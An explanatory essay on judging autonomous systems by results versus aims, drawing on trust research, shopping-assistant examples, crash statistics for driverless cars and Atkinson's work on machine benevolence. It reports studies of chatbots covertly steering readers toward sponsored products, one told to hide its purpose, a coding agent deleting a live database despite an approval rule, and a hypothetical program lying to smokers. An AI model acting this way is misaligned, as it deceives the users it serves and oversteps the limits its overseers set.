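# Whether autonomous systems act for the user's benefit: judging machines by their intentions and by their outputs

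## Two ways of assessing an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions over time without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless cars and software that shops or books travel for its user. People can assess such a system by what it produces, including how often it succeeds, what mistakes it makes, and what harm it does. They can also assess it by what it is trying to achieve, and for whom. The two assessments often agree, so they are easy to confuse.

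Two shopping assistants could make the same purchases for a year even if one picks whatever suits its user best and the other picks whatever pays the assistant's maker the highest commission. They would buy the same detergent, printer and winter boots at the same prices as long as the product with the highest commission was also the one that suited the user best. If a manufacturer of mediocre vacuum cleaners then doubled its commission, the first assistant would buy a good vacuum cleaner from another manufacturer and the second would buy the mediocre one.

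Output-based assessment judges a system by its results. Before the vacuum cleaner comes up, both assistants get the same mark, which is fair because their users got the same goods. Intention-based assessment judges a system by the aims and reasons that produce its results. It can distinguish the assistants even at that stage, provided that somebody can find out what their aims are. Output-based assessment is still necessary, because an assistant that is devoted to its user but keeps ordering boots in the wrong size is a bad assistant.

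Judging a system by its results also requires a standard, and buyers and sellers may use different ones. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) points out that an assistant may look like a poor salesman to a merchant if it shows a buyer rival brands or reports that nothing on offer meets the buyer's requirements. The same behaviour is appropriate for a system meant to serve the buyer. The paper advises merchants who want to sell to run a separate agent with an openly commercial role.

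Online travel agencies such as Booking and Expedia already earn this kind of commission, at rates that differ between hotels and airlines. They now offer conversational assistants that reduce a page of options to a sentence of advice. The agencies track conversion, the share of visitors who book. Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, observes that an assistant can raise conversion equally well by steering travellers to a high-commission mismatch or by finding them a better match. Liu's test therefore holds the traveller and the offer fixed and changes only the message. In one run, a language model wrote the message after being told that it was selling for margin. In the other, the traveller got a bare list of facts. Other language models played the travellers, and a fixed formula turned their impressions into a decision to accept or refuse.

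Across 143 such pairs, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.69 percentage points with one model as the traveller and by 3.50 points with another. The smaller effect was statistically reliable only in a larger run of 270 pairs, where it was 2.96 points. Liu picked offers where the traveller's decision could easily go either way, and no human traveller took part, so these are not rates for ordinary bookings. Some of the gap may also come from sales prose in general, since the comparison text had none.

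A commercial aim can also shape the questions an assistant asks before it recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes an assistant that asks its user mainly about the feature on which a sponsored product excels. The user answers truthfully. The part of the program that makes the recommendation has no information about the sponsorship and ranks the products faithfully on the evidence it has, but it can still recommend something worse than the user could have had. An inspector who checked only the ranking would find nothing wrong with it. In some of the paper's simulated tests, the sponsored product is the best choice, and the assistant's advice is as good as that of an assistant with no commercial aim, just as the pair of assistants gave equally good advice during their first year.

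### Two models of trust

According to *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024), researchers who study trust in AI take most of their definitions from two papers, one about organisations and one about automatic equipment.

The older one concerns people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. Vulnerability separates trust from prediction. In the paper's example, employees can predict that a boss will always punish the bearer of bad news, so they do not risk bringing him any. Likewise, a user who knew the commission rates could predict every purchase the commission-driven assistant would make and still not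 want to give it a credit card. Reliance means acting on a prediction of how something will behave, whatever its motives, and some philosophers hold that we can never owe machines more than reliance.

In this model, trustworthiness has three parts. Ability is the set of skills and characteristics that gives a party influence in a particular domain. Benevolence is how far the truster believes that the other party wants to do them good, "aside from an egocentric profit motive". Integrity is the truster's belief that the other party keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable.

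The paper's example of benevolence is a mentor who helps a junior colleague without being obliged to or rewarded for it. The paper uses the same relationship to show why ability, integrity and benevolence need separate names. A mentor may be highly skilled and known for integrity but feel no attachment to the junior. Such a mentor might use information about the junior's mistakes in whatever way helps the company most. A kind mentor who doesn't understand how the company works can also damage the junior's career.

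Benevolence and integrity are harder to tell apart. In *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*, Singh and Mayer imagine a bank whose software favours married people in mortgage decisions. A married couple who think this unfair could rate the software low on integrity but high on benevolence toward themselves. Singh and Mayer also locate benevolence in the software together with the organisation that runs it. On that view, the problem with the commission-driven assistant lies partly in the contract between its maker and the sellers.

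Lee and See applied the scheme to machines in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on why people rely on automatic equipment too much or too little. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Three kinds of information support it: performance (what the machine does and how reliably), process (how it works, and in particular whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it).

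Later researchers commonly pair these with the parts of the older model. For instance, *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions* (Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues, 2021) treats a machine's ability, benevolence and integrity as its performance, purpose and process, respectively.

| Mayer and colleagues | Lee and See | Applied to a shopping assistant |
|---|---|---|
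| Ability | Performance | Does it find good products and order the right size? |
| Integrity | Process | Does it compare products in a way the user would accept? |
| Benevolence | Purpose | Does it choose for the user's sake or for the commission? |

Benevolence and purpose are the least closely matched of these pairs. Lee and See define purpose as the degree to which people are using the automation within its designers' intent. By that definition the commission-driven assistant does very well, because it earns commission as its designers intended. Lee and See also say that purpose corresponds to benevolence and reflects a perception that the machine is well disposed toward its user. The two descriptions agree as long as the designers wanted what the user wants, which is a fair assumption about an autopilot but a poor one about a shop.

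Lee and See write that loyalty and benevolence are the most central elements of trust between people, and that both depend on the intentions of the person being trusted. But automation, they write, "lacks intentionality" and only embodies the intentions of its designers, although people may attribute motives to it as it becomes more sophisticated and takes on human features such as speech.

### Trust, trustworthiness and calibration

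Lee and See use "trust" to mean an attitude, while Mayer and colleagues use it to mean the willingness to depend on a system after weighing the risk. Wisniewski and colleagues illustrate the difference with a driver who says she trusts her navigation system to find the best route in rush hour but takes her usual road anyway. She expresses trust in the first sense, but her driving shows that she lacks it in the second. The second sense is more useful for judging a shopping assistant, because willingness to depend on the assistant is what leads a user to hand over the money.

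Trustworthiness is the property that makes trust in a system warranted, and a system can have it even if nobody trusts the system. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) reviewed 172 papers that discuss trust in connection with principles of AI ethics and found that they often used "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably. The 1995 model makes the two easy to confuse because it defines benevolence and integrity by what the trustor believes. Singh and Mayer call trustworthiness itself the trustor's evaluation of the trustee.

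Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, distinguish a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness, which is a person's assessment of it. People infer trustworthiness from cues, much as they guess from someone's talkativeness and colourful clothes that the person is an extravert. Their accuracy depends on whether relevant cues are available and whether they notice them and use them properly. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), which compares how people at a university perceive its own chatbot and ChatGPT, gives interface design as an example of a cue that has little to do with the underlying system.

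Researchers call a person's trust calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system is. Lee and See give examples of both over-trust and under-trust. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew, who trusted the system too much, did not intervene before the ship ran aground. In some paper mills, operators trusted automatic controllers too little and rejected them, losing much of the benefit the equipment could have brought.

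Both of these are mistakes about ability, and Lee and See define calibration as a match between trust and the machine's capabilities. Under that definition, a user's trust in the commission-driven assistant can be well calibrated and still misplaced. If she gives it the household budget after a year of faultless purchases, she is right that it shops well but wrong about whom it shops for. Her trust counts as miscalibrated only if calibration also requires a match with the system's aims.

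### Perceived aims and actual aims

Whether people perceive good intentions in a machine is a separate question from whether its behaviour is in fact directed at the user's good. An inferred intention is what an observer believes a machine is trying to achieve, and that belief may be wrong. Studies of trust in machines frequently measure inferred intentions and report them as trustworthiness.

Hamdan and colleagues had 23 people work with a simulated swarm of 256 robots that searched an area for targets. After each round, the participants rated their agreement with statements about the swarm, including "I believe the swarm had my best interests in mind". Each robot in a swarm follows local rules about its neighbours. These rules don't refer to anyone's interests, so the answers are information about the participants. They may not reliably predict what the participants will do, either. The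 combined trustworthiness ratings correlated with a stated willingness to rely on the swarm (0.35) but not with how soon people stepped in to redirect it, though with so few people, the lack of a correlation could be due to chance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust in AI, warns more generally that perceived trust is an inaccurate measure because users may misperceive how trustworthy a system is.

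A humanlike manner may be one source of such misperception, and the maker of a commission-driven assistant is free to give it a friendly voice. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 American Reddit users an assistant built into the site. After allowing for how intelligent the assistant seemed, people who found it more humanlike also found it more benevolent, but humanlikeness was not reliably linked to their ratings of its ability or integrity. The researchers collected these judgments at the same time, so it is unclear which influenced which.

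The clearest evidence that a system's perceived and actual aims can differ comes from an experiment in which the researchers set the aim themselves. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one from a catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot. They had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the search engine placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of readers chose one. When the chatbot had instructions to promote them, 61.2% did. Conversation alone does not explain the difference, because when a chatbot listed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% chose one, which was not statistically different from search. Only 22.3% of the readers whom the chatbot was openly persuading reported any bias. When the researchers told it to hide its purpose,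 fewer readers chose a sponsored book (40.7%), and 14.6% reported bias.

The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so the chatbot's recommendations served an aim unrelated to what the reader would enjoy. Readers still rated the chatbots above the search engine, and those who had used the persuasive one were about as likely as the rest to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. When readers learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points. Most of those who had turned down the dollar still kept their book, which a defender of output-based assessment can fairly cite. But the choice between a book and a dollar doesn't test whether a reader who was content with a sponsored book missed a better one.

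In this report, saying that a machine intends an outcome means that it chose its action to bring about that outcome, and does not imply that it is conscious. People already talk this way about simple devices. Singh and Mayer give the example of a thermostat, which can be described as believing that the room is cold and intending to warm it. They also warn that such language can hide the people and organisations behind a machine. This warning applies to the shopping assistants, since someone chose the commission rule and someone collects the money.

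An intention in this sense can be seen in how the system's choice changes when something else already secures the outcome. Suppose the sellers agree to pay the maker the top commission rate on every sale, whatever the product. The assistant that chooses by commission no longer has a reason to prefer the mediocre vacuum cleaner, because it earns no more than any other, while the assistant that chooses by the user's needs still buys the same vacuum cleaner as before.

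## What a record of good results shows

A shopper choosing between the two assistants can rarely change the commission and watch what happens. Usually she has only a record of past purchases, but a record has advantages over a theory about a machine's aims. She can check it without looking inside the program. Two people who disagree about whether machines have aims can still agree that the boots fitted. A record also includes bad purchases from any cause, whether a software bug, an outdated price list or a commission.

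A record of good results measures reliability, meaning how consistently a system does its job under given conditions. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools. It defines an agent as reliable if it produces a correct and complete outcome whenever the user has a legitimate goal. An agent therefore fails if it refuses a harmless request or drifts away from its task.

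### The rule of three

A system that has passed every trial so far may still fail sometimes. Statisticians therefore work out how high its failure rate could be before such a record became implausible. If the system fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, a paper on small medical studies, sets this chance to a low figure such as 5% and solves for p. At 5%, p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n once n is larger than about 30.

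If a system completes n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Drug researchers use this "rule of three" when a side effect has not appeared in a trial. After 3,000 trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. For someone who makes 100 purchases a year, that rate would mean less than one bad purchase per decade on average, which is fewer than most people make when they shop for themselves.

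The rule holds only if later use resembles the trials and the trials are independent. Ordering the same detergent from the same shop 3,000 times is closer to one trial than to 3,000. Somebody also has to notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who read that a drug caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. A shopping assistant's failures are hard to notice, because the owner of a mediocre vacuum cleaner seldom learns which one she could have had. Similarly, most of the e-book readers whom Salvi and colleagues' chatbot steered reported no bias.

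Suppose that an assistant acts against its user only when a seller doubles its commission, and that this happens once in 100,000 purchases. The assistant has a (1 − 0.00001)^3000, or about 97%, chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure. If it does, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 0.1%, which is correct, since the actual rate is 0.001%. But if sellers learn that doubling the commission works and start doing it for one purchase in ten, the assistant will fail 10% of the time, a hundred times the bound. The assistant has not changed, but the bound applied only to the mix of conditions in the trials, which the sellers have since changed.

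The clean record also barely helps distinguish this assistant from a devoted one. Suppose an inspector starts out thinking she is equally likely to have either. If we ignore ordinary mistakes, the devoted assistant is certain to pass 3,000 trials, and the other has a 97% chance of passing them all. After 3,000 clean trials, she should be about 51% confident that she has the devoted one. If she kept sampling purchases at random, she would need about 300,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the doubled commission at least once.

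Medical researchers face the same difficulty. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel*, a study of liver cancer, looked for RNA features that occur in tumours but not in healthy tissue. A small set of healthy samples will probably not contain a rare feature, even if it occurs in some healthy people. When the study allowed for this, the number of candidates with good evidence of absence fell from 981 to 8 under one of its criteria.

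### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best case for judging a system by its results. Crashes are easy to notice, American regulators require companies to report them, and human drivers provide a standard of comparison. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to the company's own analysis, they were involved in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was 95% lower.

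Waymo's analysts took the company's crashes from its mandatory reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. They counted every crash that injured anyone, inside or outside the car, regardless of fault. For human drivers, they used police crash records and estimates of miles driven. About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so the analysts raised the human rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction would still be roughly three quarters. They also adjusted the human rate to match the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most, because crashes are more frequent in dense areas.

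The comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers covers only surface streets, in cities with little snow, and makes no adjustment for the time of day. The human drivers include drunk, tired and distracted ones, so the cars have beaten the average driver, which is easier than beating a careful one. Waymo also acknowledges that its cars have not driven enough miles for a separate analysis of deaths.

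In three cities the cars had no crashes that caused serious injury or death, so the rule of three applies, counting millions of miles instead of trials.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Highest plausible rate per million miles (rule of three) | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

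In Los Angeles, even the highest plausible rate is less than a third of the human rate. The record in Atlanta is just as clean, but it's too short to rule out that the cars are worse than human drivers there.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which excluded incidents such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. By this standard, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes overall than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. They had 76% fewer crashes overall in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

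The close agreement on injuries is reassuring, although the researchers relied on Waymo's own crash reports and mileage. They could not calculate a rate for its competitors, which don't publish their mileage. David Harkey, the institute's president, concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

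On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes the two events that led to the order. On November 5, three of the cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. Waymo had already recalled its cars in June, after more than a dozen had entered closed work zones. A department spokesman told KQED that the November incidents came after corrective measures for the same problem (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then issued two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its vehicles and also concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026,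 *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

All of this is consistent with the 82% figure, which excludes freeways. Waymo said the incident on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, so a count of injury crashes would not have included it. Closed lanes and police roadblocks are a tiny part of ordinary driving, and hundreds of millions of miles on city streets gave little information about how the cars would handle them at freeway speed. The department's condition for lifting the ban is also about results, since Waymo must demonstrate that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

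These incidents give no reason to suspect that the cars are pursuing a bad goal. A crash costs Waymo money and hurts the passenger, so the company and its customers want much the same thing from the driving. This is partly why crash statistics work so well here. They would be far less useful for finding out whether a taxi took a longer route to pass a sponsor's restaurant.

### Why results do not settle aims

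A shopping assistant's maker can profit from a purchase that is bad for the user, so with shopping assistants the question of aims is harder to avoid. The argument that good results can't answer it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Systems with different aims can behave alike in every condition that anyone has tested.
2. Users will eventually put a system into conditions that nobody has tested.
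3. In some of those conditions, the system's aim decides what it does.
4. Therefore, good results alone do not show which aim a system has or how it will behave in those conditions.

The two assistants behaved identically in their first year even though their aims differed. There is a general reason to expect such cases. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis et al., 2017) points out that a machine's motivation to behave ethically comes from its designers, its users and regulators. These groups may want different things from the machine, and a purchase that satisfies all of them doesn't show whose wishes it is following.

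Users will almost certainly go beyond the tested conditions. Qi and colleagues observe that standard tests of AI agents tend to use clean tools and stable software, and often leave out rare events with serious consequences. They cite a coding agent that deleted a company's live database, which held records of more than a thousand users, during a code freeze. The agent's instructions required human approval before any change.

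A system's behaviour in new conditions depends on its ability as well as its aims. A car that aims to protect everyone will still drive into a work zone if it fails to recognise the barrier. The argument requires only that aims decide behaviour some of the time, as they do when the commission doubles.

Good results are some evidence of a system's aims. A long and varied record of them rules out any aim that would have produced visible failures. For example, an assistant that overcharged its user on every order would be caught within ten trials. However, the record gives no way to distinguish between aims that would have produced the same results.

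One reply is that broader testing would close the gap, and Qi and colleagues propose a way to broaden it. They sort the situations an agent may face by features such as the type of task, the tools involved and the severity of a failure. They then estimate how common each kind is in real use, and give extra weight to those where a failure would do most damage. In a trial of 24 scenarios, they looked for one agent's weaknesses, fixed what they found and cut its rate of violations from 16.7% to 4.2%. When they tried the same fixes on 13 systems, using 100 scenarios, all 13 improved and two reached a perfect score. This is useful progress, but by the rule of three, 100 scenarios without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of almost 3%, even if the scenarios are a fair sample of real use.

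Testers can do much better when they know what to look for. An inspector who suspects that an assistant works for commission can double the commission in every trial, and may learn in an afternoon what random sampling would take hundreds of thousands of purchases to uncover. But she has to think of commissions first. Twenty features of a situation that can each be present or absent make more than a million combinations. In *David J. Atkinson on autonomous systems*, an interview with Muehlhauser, the roboticist David Atkinson argues that autonomous systems have too many possible states for conventional testing to cover. New conditions also arise after testing ends, for instance when the assistant's maker signs a contract with a new sponsor.

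The inspector also succeeded by guessing what the assistant was trying to achieve. Without that guess, the commission would have been one detail among thousands. Broader testing therefore answers the argument well to the extent that testers choose conditions in which different aims would lead to different actions, but testers who do this are no longer assessing the system by its results alone.

Even a user who cares only about results has a practical reason to ask about an assistant's aims. If the assistant has already bought the vacuum cleaner that was best for her, she lost nothing, even if it chose that one for the commission. But when she decides whether to hand over next year's household budget, she has to predict the results, and knowing the assistant's aim helps her do that whenever next year may differ from last year.

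The strength of that reason depends on what she delegates. If the assistant only reorders detergent from a shop that accepts returns, conditions will hardly change, she will notice a mistake when the parcel arrives, and she can send it back. A record of prompt deliveries at fair prices is all she needs, and it's better evidence than a guess about the assistant's motives. If the assistant manages a year's household budget or a company's only copy of its customer records, the first failure could outweigh the benefits of all the earlier successes.

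## Benevolence as a property of machines

A user who cannot learn an assistant's aims from its record might prefer one whose makers gave it good aims and gave her some way to check them. The US Air Force funded research into such machines between April 2012 and April 2015. David Atkinson, the roboticist who doubts that conventional testing can cover an autonomous system's possible states, led the project at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. His final report, *The role of benevolence in trust of autonomous systems* (Atkinson, 2015), lists two goals, which were to define benevolence precisely enough for engineers to work with and to find ways for a machine to display it to the people around it.

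Atkinson had another reason for looking beyond testing besides the number of possible states. He told Muehlhauser that tests and formal methods (mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification) find mistakes in how a machine was designed or built. They make the machine more likely to behave as designed, but that reliability is only one component of trust. The commission-driven shopping assistant, for example, could behave as designed and pass every such test.

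Atkinson therefore turned to the way people judge one another. He argued that evolution has given humans a reasonably good mechanism for deciding whom to trust, and that people could use it to judge machines too if engineers understood it and built machines that supplied the evidence it uses. In *Autonomous Agents and Human Interpersonal Trust*, Atkinson and Clark (2013) warn that shortcuts which work well between people may mislead them about machines, because machines don't share human senses, reasoning or upbringing.

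The project's main example was disaster rescue. Frightened victims sometimes refuse to cooperate with a rescuer they don't trust, and human rescuers train for this. Atkinson told Muehlhauser that nobody knew whether a real victim would cooperate with a robot.

### The beliefs that make up benevolence

Mayer and colleagues made benevolence one of the three parts of trustworthiness. Atkinson divided benevolence into a "belief structure", a set of linked beliefs that a person must hold about a helper before regarding the helper as benevolent. He took most of these beliefs from earlier studies of trust between people.

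| Component | What the person believes about the helper | Applied to a shopping assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill: concern | It cares about her needs | It remembers her bad back when it compares vacuum cleaners |
| Goodwill: no opportunism | It doesn't want to exploit her dependence on it | It doesn't charge her more once she has stopped checking prices |
| No hidden ill will: no ulterior motive | It has no secret wish to harm her interests | It has no secret deal to sell her worse goods |
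| No hidden ill will: credibility | What it tells her is true | Its product descriptions are accurate |
| Disposition to act favourably | It can choose, and it leans towards what is good for her | It tends to prefer products that suit her |
| Intention to act favourably | It will act for her good when the occasion arises | It is trying to find her a good vacuum cleaner |
| Stability of intentions | Its intentions towards her last | It still tries after a manufacturer doubles the commission |
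| Competence | It can achieve something she values | It finds the right model and orders it |

A disposition is a standing tendency, while an intention is the active pursuit of a goal. A lifeguard is disposed all day to rescue swimmers, but she intends to rescue a particular swimmer only once he is in trouble.

Some of the components overlap. Atkinson notes that having no ulterior motive is the same, or nearly the same, as having no opportunism. He describes the absence of opportunism as a belief that the helper has nothing to gain. Taken literally, this would disqualify every commercial assistant, even one that charges a flat fee and always buys what suits its user best. He then explains it as having no desire to exploit the other person's dependence, a condition the flat-fee assistant can meet.

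Other components can conflict with benevolence. Atkinson includes slides from a 2013 talk in which he and his colleague Micah Clark imagined a program that lies to smokers to get them to quit. It tells a smoker that he has cancer and that his only hope is to give up cigarettes and undergo an aggressive treatment, which is really a placebo. They thought this would probably work, and asked whether it would be permissible. The program could be acting for the smoker's good, but it would lack credibility.

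The components also change in importance over time. The belief that a helper has no hidden ill will is most important at the start, when a suspicion can quickly end the relationship, and less important as other evidence builds up. This is a problem for the owner of the commission-driven assistant, who is most suspicious in the first weeks, when it is buying the right things. By the time a manufacturer might double the commission, a year of good purchases has left her the least suspicious she has been.

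Judging a helper benevolent, unlike judging it helpful, requires a belief about its reasons. A navigation system that gets a driver home through heavy traffic is helpful whatever its reasons. To think it benevolent, the driver would also have to believe that it cared about her and meant to do her good. Atkinson writes that without such beliefs, people attribute a lesser quality to the helper, such as helpfulness.

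One of two "amplifiers" that strengthen an impression of benevolence is similarity between the helper and the person being helped, though similarity is not enough by itself. Atkinson and Clark interviewed specialists about Robonaut, NASA's humanoid assistant for astronauts. The astronauts said that safety and predictability were the key to trusting it, but its developers said that dressing the robot in a spacesuit finally overcame the astronauts' distrust. This was an informal interview, not an experiment, but if the developers were right, the astronauts' trust grew without any change in what the robot would do.

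The other amplifier is acting against one's own interest, as a firefighter does by entering a burning building. It's unclear what a robot would risk by doing the same. About 40 specialists at a 2012 workshop chaired by Atkinson listed as an open question whether a machine must have "something at risk" before a person can trust it. A shopping assistant could at least act against its maker's interest by recommending a product that pays no commission. But a maker who knew how well this wins trust could program the assistant to do it occasionally on cheap items.

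### Help that nobody has to give

People see help as less benevolent when they think the helper had no choice. Atkinson told Muehlhauser that people normally presume others act freely, and then look for signs of compulsion, such as orders or professional duties. But they assume that a machine has no choice because someone programmed it. Atkinson added that some studies suggest this assumption can change when a machine's behaviour is complex and somewhat unpredictable, because people then begin to credit it with mental states, including the ability to choose.

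Under Atkinson's own belief structure, benevolence requires only a disposition to act favourably, which in turn requires a mechanism for choosing and a bias towards certain outcomes. A shopping assistant that compares forty vacuum cleaners and picks one has such a mechanism, even though somebody wrote the program. If benevolence required freedom from programming, no machine could have it.

There is also a reason to think the weaker condition is the right one. Orders and penalties count against benevolence because they offer another explanation for the help. If a clerk is polite only because his manager is watching, his politeness is little evidence that he cares. But a nurse doesn't seem less benevolent because her character makes it impossible for her to neglect a patient. An assistant that serves its user only while a regulator is monitoring it is like the clerk, while one programmed to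 look for whatever serves its user best is closer to the nurse, because its programming explains why it acts for the user's benefit. Someone can still object that the credit belongs to the programmers, but whether a machine can deserve credit is a separate question from whether its behaviour is directed at the user's good.

If unpredictable behaviour makes a machine seem more able to choose, engineers who use it to make a machine seem free may also weaken people's belief that its intentions are stable. A rescue robot that paused before choosing one of several exits might look more like a free agent, but a victim would have less reason to expect it to stay with her.

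### From a belief to a requirement

The belief structure describes what people must think about a machine. To build one that deserves those thoughts, engineers need requirements, which are statements of what the machine must do. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Atkinson traced one chain of them from the belief that a helper has no hidden ill will:

1. The system provides information to its user.
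2. It starts the communication itself, and volunteers information that is important to people.
3. It discloses any disposition it has that could lead to harm to a person's interests.
4. It recognises when its own behaviour could cause such harm.

Each step makes the previous one more specific or supplies something the previous one needs. For example, a machine can't warn anyone about a harmful disposition unless it can recognise harm. Atkinson gave only the types and titles of these requirements, with a sentence or so on some of them, and said it was too early to judge their quality or completeness. The project aimed to specify what a machine must do and let designers work out how.

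Under the third requirement, the commission-driven shopping assistant would have to tell its user on the first day that it would buy her a worse vacuum cleaner if the manufacturer paid enough. She would learn this before it made any bad purchases, whereas a record of results could reveal it only afterwards.

The requirement is hard to satisfy. The assistant would need accurate information about the user's interests and about its own tendencies, including how it would act in situations it has never encountered. Its maker, who profits from the commission, would also have to want it to disclose those tendencies.

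Atkinson said that a good requirement has to be verifiable, but a requirement that an assistant disclose its dispositions is hard to check. If an assistant discloses nothing, it may have nothing to disclose, it may not have detected its own disposition, or its maker may have switched the disclosures off. To tell these apart, an inspector needs a way to find out the assistant's dispositions without relying on its disclosures.

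### What experts valued and what they chose

The project also surveyed people about what they want from autonomous systems. Atkinson and Clark recruited specialists and others involved in developing or adopting such systems, because these people would influence which machines came into use. Of 38 participants, 31 answered every mandatory question. Participants rated how important 28 qualities were for a good autonomous agent. They then read six scenarios and chose whether to rely on a machine or a person in each. They could also say they had no preference, which the researchers counted as accepting the machine.

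The scenarios ranged from a driverless taxi at an unfamiliar airport to a robot surgeon for a torn tendon. In one, a train carrying hazardous chemicals had derailed in a suburb, and the participant had to decide whether to send in a robot or a human team first. In another, the participant was adrift in a damaged boat with two other survivors and had the deciding vote on whether to switch on an automatic captain.

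Participants rated three qualities most important: that the agent's behaviour would not harm people or their interests, that the agent could achieve the desired result, and that any mistakes it made would cause no harm. Participants' ratings of these qualities had no statistically significant correlation with their choices in any scenario. Atkinson and Clark suggest that the beliefs that guide such decisions may not be the ones people think of when they reflect in general terms.

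That may be right, but the survey is weak evidence for it. With 31 participants, a correlation had to reach about 0.36 to count as significant, so the survey could easily have missed a modest one. If nearly everyone rated safety as very important, the ratings also varied little, which would make any correlation harder to detect.

Other qualities did correlate with the choices, but which ones did varied by scenario. People who cared more about being able to see what a machine is doing were more likely to choose the robot carer for an elderly mother (0.44) and less likely to choose the automatic captain (−0.39). The researchers compared 28 qualities with choices in six scenarios, which makes 168 tests. They found nine significant results at the 5% threshold, and chance alone would produce about eight.

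Participants' judgments of risk and benefit were more closely related to their choices. Those who saw more benefit in the machine were more likely to choose it in four of the six scenarios, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.63. Those who saw more risk were less likely to choose it, also in four scenarios. However, participants gave these judgments after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choice.

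The survey provides less evidence about benevolence. Atkinson and Clark sorted the 28 qualities into competence, predictability, safety and openness, with no category for goodwill. They put "helpful", meaning that the agent assists people whenever it can, under predictability. They measured goodwill separately, using a questionnaire designed for judging people, which asked whether the machines seemed to care about the participant and have the participant's interests at heart. These ratings did not correlate with the choices in any scenario either. Perhaps goodwill matters little to specialists deciding whether to use a robot surgeon, or perhaps 31 specialists were too few to reveal its effect. In either case, the results don't show what a frightened person in a burning building would want.

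### The warehouse fire

A second study was meant to investigate that. Atkinson and Clark built a warehouse in Second Life, an online virtual world, and planned to recruit 260 of its adult users who had no expertise in AI or robotics. They would pay each participant about $4 and exclude anyone whose screening answers suggested a risk of post-traumatic stress.

Participants would believe their task was to find a briefcase in a maze of pallets and bring it to an office. A few seconds after they picked it up, an alarm would sound, followed by an explosion. Fire and debris would block the way back, and the smoke would thicken every half minute or so. One exit would still be usable, but participants would be unlikely to find it without help from a robot in the warehouse.

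The researchers planned to test four combinations of robot and description. Some participants would meet FireBot, which looked like firefighting equipment, and others would meet JanitorBot, a cleaning robot. The instructions would describe the robot either as pre-programmed, with little choice about what to do, or as able to choose among many actions to achieve its goals. A control group would learn nothing about the robot in advance, and the robot would ignore them.

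Afterwards, participants would rate the robot's trustworthiness and benevolence. They would also say whether it had anything to gain by helping them, and whether it was supposed to help or had a choice. The software would record their movements and where they looked, and the researchers hoped to use data like this to study how people cooperated with the robot.

Comparing the two descriptions of the same robot would have been a good test of whether people call a machine benevolent only if they believe it has a choice. The comparison between FireBot and JanitorBot would have been harder to interpret. The researchers intended the robot's role to change how competent it seemed at rescue, but the role also changes whether rescue is its duty. According to Atkinson, people give less credit for help that a profession requires. FireBot might therefore have seemed more competent but less generous,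 and the two effects could have cancelled out.

The trials were incomplete when the grant expired, and Atkinson's final report gives no findings from them. Later experiments took up the question of how people respond to a robot's apparent goodwill. Even if the trials had been completed, they would have shown only what people believed. Both robots followed the researchers' scripts, whatever the instructions said about choice, so a higher benevolence rating for one would not have meant that it cared more about getting people out.

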